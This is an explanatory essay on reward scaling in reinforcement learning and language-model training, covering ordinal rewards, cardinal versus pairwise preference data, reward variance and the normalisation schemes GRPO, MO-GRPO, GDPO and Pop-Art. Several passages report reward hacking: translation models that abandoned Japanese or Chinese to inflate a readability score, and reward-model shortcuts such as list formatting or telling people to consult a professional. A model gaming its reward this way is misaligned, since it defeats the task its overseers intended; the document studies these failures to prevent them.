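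Weng's solution is to compare runs with a reference, such as the path of a robot that took acceptable risks or a good human player's game in a strategy game. Each reward's score is the number of reference rewards it equals or beats, and a neutral reward scores zero.

In this method, the choice of reference determines the gaps between reward values, which their order alone does not. If the reference contains one big reward and one small one, a big reward counts for 2 and a small one for 1. If it contains one big reward and nine small ones, a big reward counts for 10 and a small one for 9. These are the two sets of numbers from Weng's earlier example, so the choice of reference decides whether the risky or the steady action ranks higher. Weng states that picking a reference point implicitly defines a numerical reward function. The method's advantage is that an expert may find it easier to identify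 a good run than to assign a number to each reward.

Zap and colleagues use the grades more directly. Their system learns how often each action leads to each grade. It then scores each action by the probability that it gets a better grade than an alternative, counting ties as half and averaging over all the alternatives, and chooses the action with the highest score. Giving each action a single score avoids cycles of preference within a single decision, but that score depends on which other actions are available.

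They tested the method on two standard control tasks, CartPole (balancing a pole on a cart) and Acrobot (swinging up a jointed arm). They compared their ordinal learner with two ordinary learners, one trained on the original rewards and the other on altered rewards that kept the same order. After 160 episodes of CartPole with neural-network learners, the ordinal learner and the ordinary learner with the original rewards both scored close to 150 out of 200, while the learner with altered rewards stayed below 100. After 1,000 episodes, all three were comparable. On Acrobot, after 1,000 episodes, the learner with altered rewards won about 60% of episodes, while the other two won nearly all of them.

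The method worked on these tasks, but the comparison provides little evidence about whether the right order is enough. Zap and colleagues altered the rewards by subtracting the lowest reward from each one and dividing by 100, which leaves the relative sizes of the gaps between rewards unchanged. The division cannot affect which policy is best, but the subtraction can, because episodes differ in length. The experiment therefore shows that ordinary learners can be sensitive to the unit and zero point of the rewards. Testing whether order is enough would require changing the relative sizes of the gaps and checking the resulting policy against what people want.

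Patel, Wang and Dhillon (2026) apply the ordinal idea to language models in *ODRPO*, starting from the problem that language models used as judges give inconsistent grades. They had one judge score eight responses to each of 1,000 prompts sixteen times, on a scale from 1 to 10. The median agreement among the sixteen rankings was 0.61, where 1 means that all of them were identical.

ODRPO splits each grade into a series of pass-or-fail thresholds (at least 2, at least 3, and so on up to 10). It calculates a separate advantage for each threshold, in the style of GRPO or a related method called MaxRL, and adds them up. This is meant to stop one erratic grade from distorting the group's mean and standard deviation.

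Patel and colleagues trained two models, with 4 and 7 billion parameters, and tested them on factual grounding, conversation and instruction following. Their recommended versions of ODRPO improved the average score by 1.2% to 3.3% relative to the method those versions were built on. The largest gain on a single benchmark was 14.8%, from 0.142 to 0.163 on factual grounding. Instruction following got slightly worse in some configurations.

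ODRPO's advantages depend on the distances between grades as well as their order. Suppose four responses score 5, 5, 6 and 7. In the unweighted version with GRPO's normalisation, the response with a 6 gains 1 for passing the threshold at 6 and loses 0.58 for failing the one at 7, so its advantage is 0.42. If the best response scores 10 instead of 7, the order is the same, but the response with a 6 now loses 0.58 at each of the four thresholds from 7 to 10. Its advantage falls to −1.31, so training makes it less likely rather than more likely. The sign also flips under plain GRPO.

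ODRPO's general objective includes the spacing between successive grades as a factor, which is always 1 for grades from 1 to 10. The results are evidence that handling each threshold separately helps with a noisy judge, but not that training can do without a scale.

### Comparisons or prices

Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, argue that language-model training should collect cardinal judgements directly. The usual data records only which of two responses to a prompt a person prefers, not by how much. In their example, model A corrects a dangerous medical error on one prompt, while model B has slightly better style on two others. B wins two of the three comparisons, although the correction is worth 100 and each style improvement is worth 0.2.

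They prove that no algorithm given only such comparisons can always find the model people would most prefer among those available, because training has to trade off prompts against one another and the data does not show how much each prompt matters. In one training run they tracked, the overall loss fell, but 27% of the monitored prompts ended with a higher loss than at the start.

Standard methods try to estimate how much better one response is than another from how often people choose it. Most of them rely on the Bradley-Terry model, which assumes that people pick the better response more often when the difference in quality is larger. Whitfill and Slocum object that an obvious spelling mistake and dangerous medical advice will each lead nearly everyone to prefer the other response, even though the medical advice matters far more. Most datasets also contain only one comparison per pair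 of responses, so there is no frequency to measure.

Their alternative is to ask people how much they would pay for the better response. Five people gave more than 25,000 such judgements, which took an estimated 6% to 10% longer than simple comparisons. A model trained on the prices predicted held-out prices with 56% less squared error than one trained on comparisons. This test favoured the first model, because it was trained on the same kind of data it had to predict. Models trained with the price data also did better on outside benchmarks such as Arena-Hard, a set of difficult user requests, which is stronger evidence. However, the prices were hypothetical, so people didn't have to pay what they said they would.

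The theorem applies to comparisons between definite responses. Comparisons between gambles could supply the missing information, which is how much better one outcome is than another. Muslimani and colleagues let people rank mixtures of trajectories as well as single ones. Ranking a 90% chance of success and a 10% chance of a crash against staying parked bounds the crash penalty, which ranking the three certain outcomes cannot do. Anyone who fits a reward to human rankings has to decide which kind of comparison to collect.

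### Correct rankings that teach slowly

Gaps between scores also affect how quickly a system learns. Suppose a language model gives a good answer with probability *p* and a bad one otherwise, and the good answer scores *g* points more. If a single parameter θ controls *p* through the usual logistic function, the slope of the expected reward is

dJ/dθ = p(1 − p) g

When *p* is one half, a gap of 1 gives a slope of 0.25 and a gap of 0.1 gives a slope of 0.025. Both scores rank the answers correctly, but the second gives a training signal one tenth as strong.

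Razin and colleagues prove a general version of this for models with many possible responses. They measure the reward variance, the average squared distance between a response's score and the mean score, over the responses the model is likely to give. As the variance falls, the time needed to raise the expected reward by a given amount grows at least as fast as the inverse cube root of the variance. A thousandfold drop in variance raises this lower limit on the time tenfold.

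They also prove that a reward model that ranks every pair of responses correctly can be arbitrarily slow to improve the true reward, while one that ranks almost every pair wrongly can be fast. The inaccurate model can be fast because it gives one good response a high score and all other responses much lower scores.

In their main experiment, they trained a language model with 2.8 billion parameters, using a high-quality reward model as the true reward. They made a copy of this reward model that kept its ranking of responses but shrank the differences between their rewards. They also trained five reward models on preference data. These five models ranked pairs of the language model's own responses correctly only 59% to 66% of the time. They put all the rewards on the same overall scale to compare them fairly. The reward variance was 0.111 for the perfectly accurate copy and between 0.314 and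 0.630 for the five trained models.

The copy raised the true reward much more slowly than the less accurate models did. For the first couple of passes through the data, training on one of the trained models even worked better than training on the true reward. After one pass, the gain in true reward had a correlation of 0.83 with a reward's variance and −0.28 with its accuracy on the language model's own responses.

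Accuracy matters more as training continues. With an inaccurate reward model, the true reward levels off sooner and may start to fall. An average of variance and accuracy best predicted the gain after one pass, with a correlation of 0.94.

GRPO's normalisation removes part of this problem but does not correct uneven gaps between scores. Three responses that score 0, 0.5 and 1 get advantages of −1.22, 0 and 1.22. If they score 0, 0.99 and 1, the order is the same but the advantages are −1.41, 0.70 and 0.72, so training reinforces the second-best response almost as strongly as the best.

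## How a term with a wide spread dominates the others

The terms in a composite reward rarely have the same size gap between their scores for good and bad behaviour. If correctness and style each have a weight of 1, they will matter equally only if their scores vary by similar amounts.

### Weight times spread

A reward term affects training only through differences between the scores it gives. If every response gets the same score for style, the style term adds the same amount to every total, so it has no effect on training at any weight. If the scores differ, the typical difference the term makes to the total is its weight multiplied by its spread, the standard deviation of its values over the behaviour being compared.

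Suppose the delivery company subtracts 2 points per collision, which is just enough to rank the careful run above the reckless one. Over a month of runs, the number of parcels delivered has a spread of 10 and the number of collisions a spread of 0.5. The delivery term has a weighted spread of 1 × 10 = 10, and the collision term 2 × 0.5 = 1. If the two vary independently, collisions account for about 1% of the variance in the total, despite having twice the weight. Later in training, the robot may deliver nearly the same number of parcels every day. Once the spread of deliveries falls to 1, the two terms contribute equally to the variance, although their weights have not changed.

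An uneven split like this can be correct. If one collision should cancel out two delivered parcels, and deliveries vary far more than collisions, then deliveries should decide most comparisons. But it is a mistake to treat the weights as shares of influence.

The same thing happens when a language model grades responses against a rubric, a list of separate criteria. In *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking*, Fan, Wu and colleagues (2026) measured the gap between the average scores of responses that satisfy a criterion and those that don't. A criterion's effect on the total is its weight multiplied by this gap. With the model Mistral-7B as the judge, the gap averaged about 22 points, with a standard deviation of about 9 across criteria. At equal weights, a criterion one standard deviation above the average therefore counted about two and a half times as much as one that was one standard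 deviation below. Replacing equal weights with the benchmark's official importance weights did not reliably help. The share of groups ranked entirely correctly fell in four of ten settings and stayed the same in two.

A term's spread also depends on the fraction θ of responses that satisfy its criterion. If satisfying it adds Δ to the score, the spread is Δ√(θ(1 − θ)). This is 0.5Δ for a style criterion that half the responses meet, and about 0.1Δ for a safety criterion that 99% meet. If the two terms have the same weight and the same Δ, style has about five times the influence on average, although in the rare group that contains an unsafe response, that response still scores the full Δ lower on the safety term.

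### How often a term pays out

A term's influence over a whole run depends on the spread of its total, which depends in turn on how often the agent receives it. A reward of 0.01 per step adds up to 10 over 1,000 steps, ten times a reward of 1 for finishing the task. A run that receives the per-step reward at every step and never finishes scores 10, while a run that receives it on 800 steps and then finishes scores 9.

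A term's influence depends on how much its total varies between runs, not on how large the total is. If every run lasts 1,000 steps and earns 0.01 at each step, the term adds 10 to every return and changes nothing. Suppose instead that each step earns either 0.01 or nothing, with equal probability. If the steps are independent, the rewards mostly even out, and the total has a spread of only about 0.16. If a run earns the reward either at every step or at none, the spread is 5, whereas a final reward of 1 that half the runs earn has a spread of 0.5. Small, frequent rewards therefore dominate when they depend on something a policy does consistently, such as driving fast, and designers usually use them for that kind of behaviour.

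*Making Complex Decisions*, a chapter of Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's textbook *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, gives an example small enough to solve exactly. A robot starts in the bottom left corner of a grid four squares wide and three high, with one square blocked. The run ends with a reward of +1 if the robot reaches the top right square, or −1 if it reaches the square below that. Each move goes in the intended direction with probability 0.8 and slips to each side with probability 0.1. If the robot hits a wall, it stays where it is. All the other squares give the same reward at every step, and the best policy depends on that reward's value.

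| Reward per step | Best policy |
|---|---|
| Below −1.6284 | Head for the nearest exit, even if it is the −1 |
| −0.4278 to −0.0850 | Take the shortest route to the +1 and risk falling into the −1 |
| −0.04 | Go the long way round instead of taking the shortcut past the −1 |
| −0.0221 to 0 | Take no risks at all, even if that means walking into walls |
| Above 0 | Avoid both exits forever |

Other policies are best in the ranges between these. The final rewards are the same in every row. A penalty of 0.085 per step, less than a tenth of the final reward, is enough to make the shortcut worth the danger.

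The hint in AIMA-exercises' *Exercise 17.7* gives the key to finding these thresholds, which is that the value of any fixed policy changes linearly with the step reward. If *r* is the reward per step and N is the average number of steps, then

expected return = P(+1) − P(−1) + N*r*

where P(+1) and P(−1) are the probabilities of ending at each exit. Take the bottom right corner, directly below the −1. The robot can push down against the wall until it happens to slip left. It then always reaches the +1, after 20.31 steps on average, so its expected return is 1 + 20.31*r*. Or it can move left straight away. One time in nine it slips up into the −1 before it gets clear, and the run lasts 10.28 steps on average, so its expected return is 0.778 + 10.28*r*. The two are equal at *r* = −0.0221, which is the published threshold. Because the safe choice takes about ten more steps, every change of 0.01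 in the step reward shifts the comparison by 0.1.

A policy that wanders incurs the step penalty many more times. In *MDP*, Hahsler simulated a randomly chosen policy in this world with a step reward of −0.04. In all 1,000 trials, it used all 100 allowed steps and got a return of −4, four times the size of either final reward.

### Which term the advantage follows

In GRPO, the behaviour being compared is a group of responses to one prompt. If R₁ to Rₖ are the terms, with their weights already included, and R is their sum, the advantage of a response *o* is

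A(*o*) = (R(*o*) − mean of R) / (standard deviation of R)

with the mean and standard deviation taken over the group. Training then maximises the following quantity, averaged over prompts:

J = average over the group of [ (1/|*o*|) × (π(*o*)/π′(*o*)) × A(*o*) ] − β KL(π, π₀)

Here π is the policy in training, π′ is the slightly older version that generated the responses, and |*o*| is the length of the response. The last part of J penalises drift from the starting model π₀.

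Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025), in *MO-GRPO*, measure a term's influence by its correlation with the advantage. If the correlation is near 1, training reinforces whatever scores well on that term. If it is near 0, training mostly ignores the term. Let σᵢ be the spread of term *i* and σ the spread of the total, and assume the group is large enough for its averages to match the true ones. Subtracting the mean has no effect on a covariance, and dividing by σ divides the covariance by σ, so

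Cov(Rᵢ, A) = Cov(Rᵢ, R) / σ = (σᵢ² + Xᵢ) / σ

where Xᵢ is the sum of the term's covariances with all the other terms. A correlation is a covariance divided by both spreads. The advantage has a spread of 1, so this gives

Corr(Rᵢ, A) = (σᵢ² + Xᵢ) / (σᵢσ)

For independent terms, Xᵢ is zero and the correlation is σᵢ/σ. If two independent terms have spreads of 1 and 5, the total has a spread of √26, or 5.10, and the correlations are about 0.20 and 0.98. A weight multiplies the spread of its term, so it can offset some of the difference. With a weight of 0.8 on the narrow term and 0.2 on the wide one, the weighted spreads are 0.8 and 1 and the correlations are 0.62 and 0.78, so the narrow term still has less influence despite having four times the weight.

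If the terms conflict, training can even lower the narrow term's score. Suppose the terms with spreads of 1 and 5 have a correlation of −0.5. The narrow term's correlation with the advantage is then −0.33, so training tends to lower its score. With two terms, this happens whenever their correlation is below minus the ratio of the narrow spread to the wide one, which is −0.2 here.

*CorrGRPO* (Hu, Jing and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with four responses and three terms. Two of the terms are near duplicates, with a correlation of 0.98, and the third is only weakly related to them but has a much larger scale. The variance of a sum is the sum of all the variances and covariances, which here comes to 15.55. The third term's own variance is 91.1% of that. Putting the example's figures into the formula above, the third term has a correlation of 0.98 with the advantage, and the other two have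 a correlation of 0.31 each.

Dividing by the total's spread does not change the terms' shares within a group, because it divides them all by the same number, but it does change how much each group counts. *Plan-R1* (2025), which trains a planner for self-driving cars, treats the division as a hidden weight of 1/σ on every group and warns that it can distort the priorities designers set through the scales of their terms. For example, suppose a correct answer earns 1 and good style earns 0.1. On one prompt, half the responses are correct and all have the same style, so the advantages are +1 and −1. On another, every response is correct and half have good style, so the advantages are also +1 and −1. Style therefore drives the update on the second prompt as strongly as correctness does on the first.

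Removing the division did not help in a test by Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *GDPO*. They trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters to call external tools, using a format term that was either 0 or 1 and a correctness term that ran from −3 to 3. Before training, 4.7% of the model's test outputs had the correct format. GRPO raised this to 76.3%, but GRPO without the division brought it down to 0%, averaged over five runs, even though the correctness reward rose higher than under ordinary GRPO. The difference in range cannot be the whole explanation, since both versions added up the same two terms. One possibility is that many groups tied on correctness, and the division then enlarged their differences in format. (Spread is also not the only way for a term to win, since a model may simply find one term easier to learn than another.)

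### Giving every term the same spread

The remedy that Ichihara and colleagues propose, MO-GRPO, standardises each term within the group before adding:

A(*o*) = sum over all terms of (Rᵢ(*o*) − mean of Rᵢ) / (standard deviation of Rᵢ)

A change of unit now has no effect. If the delivery company switched from parcel counts to fractions, the term and its standard deviation would both shrink by a factor of 100, and the advantages would stay the same.

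Each standardised term has a spread of 1, so the earlier derivation gives

Corr(Rᵢ, A) = (1 + Zᵢ) / √(K + Y)

where K is the number of terms, Zᵢ is the sum of term *i*'s correlations with the others, and Y is the sum of the Z values for all the terms. If the terms are uncorrelated, every one of them has a correlation of 1/√K with the advantage, whatever its original spread. That is 0.71 for two terms and 0.58 for three.

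Two terms always have equal influence under this formula, even if they are correlated. With three or more, a term has more influence if it correlates with the others. In the example from Hu and colleagues, the two near-duplicates would each have a correlation of 0.90 with the advantage, while the third term would have a correlation of 0.53. Standardising has other drawbacks, such as enlarging differences too small to matter, but it prevents a term from dominating merely because of its scale.

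### Fifty actions and three noisy terms

Ichihara and colleagues first compared the methods on a bandit problem, in which a system repeatedly chooses from a fixed set of actions and sees only the reward for its choice. There were 50 actions, each with a hidden value drawn from a normal distribution with a spread of 1. The first reward term was this value plus noise with a spread of 10. The second was the value plus noise with a spread of 1, minus a tenth of the first term, so the two tended to move in opposite directions. The third was the value plus noise with a spread of 0.1. They ran the experiment with five random seeds, each for 5,000 steps with groups of eight samples.

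The same action gives the highest average value for all three terms, so the task requires no trade-off. Even so, GRPO learned the second and third terms slowly or not at all, as did Dr. GRPO, a variant that does not divide by the total's spread. MO-GRPO improved all three terms and found a better policy sooner.

The correlation formula helps explain this, because it does not distinguish spread that comes from noise from spread that comes from real differences. If the system begins by choosing at random, the first term has a correlation of about 0.97 with the advantage and the third about 0.30, although the third is by far the more reliable guide to an action's value. Noise averages out over enough samples, so in this experiment the wide term mainly slowed learning. A wide term can do more lasting harm when it rewards the wrong behaviour.

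### Translations that were no longer in Japanese

One term dominated the other when Ichihara and colleagues trained three language models, each with about 3 billion parameters, to translate English into easy-to-read Japanese. The reward was the sum of two automatic scores. BLEURT estimates translation quality by comparing the output with a reference, and jReadability estimates how easy a Japanese text is to read. GPT-4o-mini, which played no part in the training, then compared each trained model's translations with those of the original model. A win rate of 50% would mean no improvement.

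| Model | Method | Quality | Readability | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sarashina | Before training | 0.66 | 0.70 | 50.0% |
| | GRPO | 0.62 | 0.86 | 66.0% |
| | Dr. GRPO | 0.67 | 0.73 | 68.4% |
| | MO-GRPO | 0.69 | 0.76 | 76.8% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | Before training | 0.67 | 0.66 | 50.0% |
| | GRPO | 0.65 | 0.74 | 53.0% |
| | Dr. GRPO | 0.67 | 0.66 | 69.6% |
| | MO-GRPO | 0.67 | 0.67 | 88.8% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Before training | 0.65 | 0.67 | 50.0% |
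| | GRPO | 0.60 | 0.90 | 35.6% |
| | Dr. GRPO | 0.63 | 0.77 | 42.6% |
| | MO-GRPO | 0.66 | 0.69 | 68.8% |

GRPO raised readability and lowered quality in all three models. The effect was largest in Llama, which avoided difficult Japanese words and eventually stopped writing Japanese. In one example, Llama replaced the English source with a simpler English sentence, which scored 0.99 for readability and 0.57 for quality. The model trained with MO-GRPO produced a Japanese translation that scored 0.40 for readability and 0.69 for quality.

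The summed reward ranks these two outputs incorrectly, by 1.56 to 1.09. The Japanese translation would score higher only if a point of quality counted for more than 4.9 points of readability. Adding the raw scores made a point of each count equally, just as counting parcels had set the penalty for a collision.

Readability also had the wider spread, varying 2.4 to 3.4 times as much as quality in Llama's translations of four kinds of text. Those figures compare translations of different passages, whereas GRPO compares translations of the same one, but readability had the wider spread during Sarashina's training too. Ichihara and colleagues also found that the two scores were negatively correlated during training. If one spread is three times the other, any correlation below about −0.33 is enough for training to lower the term with the narrower spread, which would account for the fall in quality.

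English-to-Chinese translation gave similar results with a different readability score. After GRPO training, 68.7% of Llama's outputs were not in Chinese, compared with 14.7% before training and 5.6% after MO-GRPO training. The win rate was 33.2% for GRPO and 71.7% for MO-GRPO. Ichihara and colleagues then repaired the readability term by adding a large penalty for text in the wrong language. This cut GRPO's non-Chinese outputs to 1.2% and raised its win rate to 71.5%, close to MO-GRPO's 74.0% with the same repair. So the failure required both a flawed readability score and enough influence from that score on training, and correcting either one removed most of the damage.

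Larger groups did not help GRPO. When the number of samples per prompt rose from two to six, Sarashina's readability with GRPO rose from 0.77 to 0.87 and its quality fell from 0.67 to 0.64, while the scores with MO-GRPO hardly changed. Among larger models, GRPO lowered quality slightly in Llama3-8B, from 0.59 to 0.57, but not in Qwen2.5-7B.

Standardising within each group may not be essential. Ichihara and colleagues also fixed each term's mean and spread in advance, using older translation data, and this prevented the reward hacking almost as well. They concluded that the terms need only be on a reasonable scale, but cautioned that fixed statistics may not suit other kinds of text.

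In Ichihara and colleagues' last experiment, the models had to follow general instructions. One term was a reward model's score, which tends to favour long answers, and the other rewarded answers close to a reference length. GRPO raised Qwen's reward-model score from 5.55 to 5.81 but lowered its length score from 0.42 to 0.36. MO-GRPO left both almost unchanged, at 5.51 and 0.44. The researchers consider this the best outcome when two important terms conflict, but it also means the training achieved very little. Someone who cared more about answer quality than length might prefer GRPO's result.

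The evidence for MO-GRPO comes from automatic judges rather than people, and every test except the bandit problem had only two terms. MO-GRPO also gives all terms equal influence, which Ichihara and colleagues acknowledge is unsuitable when one term matters more than another, such as safety over style. They suggest multiplying each standardised term by a weight but did not test this.

### When the scale of the whole reward matters

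Multiplying every term by the same number leaves their relative influence unchanged, but this works only if it really is every term. Language-model training often includes one that designers may not count, the penalty for drifting from the starting model. Without GRPO's normalisation, the quantity to maximise is

J(π) = E[R(*o*)] − β KL(π, π₀)

where E is the average over responses from the policy π. The KL divergence is the average of log(π(*o*)/π₀(*o*)) over the same responses. *Reward Budgeting Reduces Premature Convergence in Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning* (2026) therefore puts both parts inside one average:

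J(π) = E[ R(*o*) − β log(π(*o*)/π₀(*o*)) ]

Written this way, the penalty is a term with weight β. It differs from the other terms only in that its value depends on the policy as well as the response. Doubling R without changing β halves the penalty's weight relative to R.

The optimal policy shows the effect exactly:

π\*(*o*) = π₀(*o*) exp(R(*o*)/β) / Z

Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Solving the formula for R(*o*) and substituting the result into J gives J(π) = β log Z − β KL(π, π\*). A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two policies are the same, so J is largest, and the policy best, when π equals π\*. Physicists call the form of π\* the Boltzmann distribution, and *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026) traces its use in control theory to work by Kappen in 2005 and Todorov in 2007.

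The reward appears in the formula only as R/β, so doubling the reward has the same effect as halving β. Suppose the starting model gives a good answer 10% of the time and a bad one 90% of the time, the good answer scores 1 point more, and β is 0.5. The optimal policy then gives the good answer 45% of the time. If the good answer scores 2 points more, that rises to 86%. Adding a constant to every score doesn't change the policy, because Z cancels it.

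GRPO applies the drift penalty outside the advantage and divides the advantage by the spread of the rewards. Doubling the whole reward therefore changes neither the advantages nor their balance with the penalty. Dr. GRPO does not divide by the spread, so doubling the reward doubles the advantages and halves the penalty's relative weight.

MO-GRPO adds up the standardised terms without rescaling the sum, so the number of terms can also upset the balance between the reward and the drift penalty. With four uncorrelated terms, the advantages have a spread of 2, compared with 1 for a single term. A designer who goes from one term to four would therefore have to double β to keep the drift penalty at the same relative weight.

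## Putting terms on one scale before adding them

Besides standardising terms as MO-GRPO does, a designer can divide each term by a fixed number, cap its large values, or compress it so that further gains count for less. All of these methods change how much one term counts relative to another, and some also change the relative sizes of the gaps within a term.

### Dividing by a fixed number

The simplest method is to divide by the highest achievable score. Mehrab, Alomari and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning-Guided Part-Level Visual Grounding via Reinforcement Learning*, do this for a model that finds objects and their parts in images. Each term runs from 0 to 1, or from −1 to 0 if it is a penalty. They give overlap with the correct region a weight of 2 and every other term a weight of 1, then divide the total by the maximum possible, which is 12 points for a whole object and 14 for a part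 because two terms apply only to parts.

Dividing a term by a constant, such as its maximum, keeps the order of its values and the relative sizes of the gaps between them. Dividing by the maximum also removes the effect of units, since a distance is the same fraction of the maximum in metres as in kilometres. But the maximum is unrelated to how much the term is worth. The delivery company divided by the maximum when it recorded parcels as a fraction of the 100 loaded, and this made a collision count as much as 100 parcels.

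Nor does dividing by the maximum give terms equal influence, because two terms with the same range can still have different spreads.

Peschl, Oliehoek and colleagues (2022), in *MORAL*, divide by an expert's return instead. Their system learns from several experts' demonstrations. For each expert, it learns a reward function *f* and a policy that imitates the expert. If J is the imitating policy's average return under *f*, the rescaled term is

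*f* / |J|

Each imitator now has a return of 1 (or −1) on its own term, so every term is measured in units of one expert's performance. Because J covers a whole run, the division also corrects for how often a term is nonzero.

Peschl and colleagues needed a common scale because they learn the weights from a person's choices between pairs of runs. They assume the Bradley-Terry model, so each choice changes the probability of every candidate set of weights. Suppose one candidate set scores the first run 1 point higher than the second, but the person picks the second. The update multiplies that set's probability by 0.27, before rescaling all the probabilities to add up to 1. For a 10-point gap, the factor would be 0.00005. With large rewards, a single choice could rule out most of the possible weights.

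Dividing each term by the expert's return on that term fails when the return is close to zero, because the penalty for an event grows as the expert gets better at avoiding it. Suppose an expert courier delivers 90 parcels a day and has one collision every 100 days. After the division, each parcel adds 1/90 and each collision subtracts 100, so at equal weights one collision cancels 9,000 parcels.

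### Clipping

Clipping became common through Atari games. *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2013) used the same settings to train on seven games. Because the games' scores differed greatly in size, it replaced every positive reward with 1 and every negative reward with −1 during training. This limited the size of the updates, so one learning rate worked for all the games. The paper warned that the system could no longer tell large rewards from small ones.

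*Learning values across many orders of magnitude* (van Hasselt, Guez and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of Ms. Pac-Man, where a pellet earns 25 points and a ghost up to 1,600. The most valuable ghost is worth 64 pellets, but clipping makes it worth the same as one. The system therefore learns to collect rewards as often as possible, whatever their size. According to *Return-based Scaling* (2021), this happens to suit the design of many Atari games. It would not suit driving, where clipping every penalty to −1 would penalise a collision no more than an unnecessary lane change.

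Their alternative, Pop-Art, leaves the rewards alone and rescales what the network has to predict. The systems they trained estimate the future reward, Y, that will follow each action. Pop-Art keeps a running mean μ and spread σ of these targets, and handles each new target in three steps:

1. It updates the mean and spread to new values, μ′ and σ′.
2. It adjusts the network's last layer so that the predictions, converted back to the original units, stay the same. If that layer computes *wh* + *b*, the new values are *w*′ = σ*w*/σ′ and *b*′ = (σ*b* + μ − μ′)/σ′.
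3. It trains the network to predict (Y − μ′)/σ′.

Without the second step, each change of scale would make correct predictions wrong. Pop-Art makes the targets easier to learn without changing the task. It applies the same positive affine change to the whole return, so the ghost is still worth 64 pellets.

On 57 Atari games, Pop-Art did at least as well as clipping on 32. Its median advantage was 0.4% and its mean advantage was 34%. In Ms. Pac-Man, the Pop-Art system learned to hunt ghosts. In Time Pilot, it learned to shoot the mothership quickly, which earns many points and leads to the next level, but the clipped system shot at anything that moved and scored more in the long run. Van Hasselt and colleagues attributed Pop-Art's lower score partly to short-sightedness, since both systems took account of rewards only a dozen or so seconds ahead.

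*Multi-task Deep Reinforcement Learning with PopArt* (2018) reports a harder test, in which a single system had to play all 57 games. With Pop-Art, its median score was 110% of human performance on clipped rewards and 101% on unclipped rewards. A baseline without Pop-Art barely reached 60% on clipped rewards and was close to 0% on unclipped rewards.

Pop-Art does not solve every problem of scale. In an experiment from *Self-discovering RL in the Era of Experience* (2026), multiplying the rewards of a simple game by 1,000 cut an ordinary learner's score from 0.99 to almost zero, while a learner with Pop-Art scored 1.00. When the rewards were divided by 1,000 instead, both scored about 0.01.

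### Bending the scale

None of these methods stops a surplus on one term from making up for a failure on another. Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, limit such trades by bending each term's scale. They worked with two reward models, one for helpfulness and one for harmlessness, both fitted to people's choices with the Bradley-Terry model. If a response scores *r* and a reference response scores *r*₀, the probability that a person prefers the first is

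p = 1 / (1 + exp(−(*r* − *r*₀)))

Wang and colleagues replace each score with log p before adding. They illustrate the effect with two responses, one balanced and one lopsided:

| Response | p on first term | p on second term | Sum of scores above reference | Sum of log p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced | 0.90 | 0.90 | 4.39 | −0.21 |
| Lopsided | 0.45 | 0.99 | 4.39 | −0.81 |

The raw scores tie, but the balanced response has the higher transformed score. A sum of logarithms is the logarithm of a product, so the transformed totals correspond to 0.90 × 0.90 = 0.81 and 0.45 × 0.99 ≈ 0.45. If the judgements on the two terms are independent, each product is the probability that a response beats the reference on both.

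As the raw score rises, log p increases at a rate of 1 − p per point. For the lopsided response, this rate is 0.55 on the first term and 0.01 on the second, so a small increase in the weak term's raw score raises the total 55 times as much as the same increase in the strong term's. Because log p cannot exceed 0, the lopsided response cannot total more than log 0.45, or −0.80, however well it does on the second term. A high score on one term can still make up for a smaller shortfall on the other. For example, a response with probabilities of 0.85 and 0.99 has a product of 0.84 and beats the balanced response.

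The bend also discourages reward hacking. In the previous section's formula for the optimal policy, with β set to 1, raising p from 0.99 to 0.999 makes a response ten times as likely if training uses raw scores, but only 1% more likely if it uses log p. Reward models are unlikely to be reliable enough to justify the larger change.

The designer still has to choose each term's reference, which affects the balance between terms much as a weight does. A low reference makes a term level off early, so training concentrates on the other terms. For harmlessness alone, Wang and colleagues used variations on "I can't answer that" as the reference. For helpfulness alone, they used the estimated 85th percentile of the starting model's scores. They lowered both references when they combined the terms, because each goal is harder to reach when a model is trained on both.

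They compared the transformed sum with the best of nine weighted sums of raw scores. A response counted as a win if a separate, larger reward model scored it above the starting model's median on both terms. The transformed sum did better at every level of drift from the starting model, and the gap was widest at high drift, where training on the weighted sum had begun to produce reward hacking. When they trained on one term at a time, the transform also reduced shortcuts such as formatting answers as lists or telling people to consult a professional.

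Both parts of the transform were necessary. Subtracting the reference without taking the logarithm made no difference, since it shifts the scores of all responses to a prompt by the same amount. Taking the logarithm with a reference of 0 for every prompt did worse than using raw scores.

The transform preserves how each term ranks responses but changes the gaps between their scores, so it can change which policy is best. Wang and colleagues intend this, because Bradley-Terry scores do not necessarily measure how much a response is worth.

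### GDPO step by step

Standardising differs from these methods in that the scale depends on the other responses in the group. The best-known version for language models is Group reward-Decoupled Normalization Policy Optimization (GDPO), which Liu and colleagues developed at NVIDIA. It has three steps:

1. Standardise each term within the group of responses to one prompt, which gives A₁ to Aₙ.
2. Add the results, with weights if desired: A = w₁A₁ + … + wₙAₙ.
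3. Standardise A over the whole batch, which contains the groups for many prompts.

The first two steps are the same as in MO-GRPO, apart from the weights. The third step keeps the advantages the same size regardless of the number of terms, so a designer can add terms without having to change the drift penalty. Since A already averages zero within each group, the third step only divides the whole batch by one number. When Liu and colleagues left it out, some runs failed to converge.

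Their main example has two responses and two pass-or-fail terms. The first response fails both terms, and the second passes either one or both.

| Second response passes | Totals | GRPO advantages | GDPO advantages before step 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One term | 0 and 1 | −1 and 1 | −1 and 1 |
| Both terms | 0 and 2 | −1 and 1 | −2 and 2 |

(Liu and colleagues use a slightly different formula for the standard deviation, which gives 0.71 and 1.41 in place of 1 and 2.)

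In GRPO, the gap between the totals is twice as large in the second row, but their spread also doubles, so dividing by it cancels the difference. In GDPO, each term on which the responses differ contributes −1 or 1 to each response, and a tied term contributes nothing. Passing both terms therefore produces an update twice as strong as passing only one.

GRPO without the division by the standard deviation also separates the two cases, with advantages of −0.5 and 0.5 in the first row and −1 and 1 in the second. The example therefore does not establish that each term needs its own standardising. Liu and colleagues argue that GDPO also preserves many more distinctions in larger groups. In a summary for a general audience, they object that GRPO can give an accurate but verbose response the same score as a brief but wrong one.

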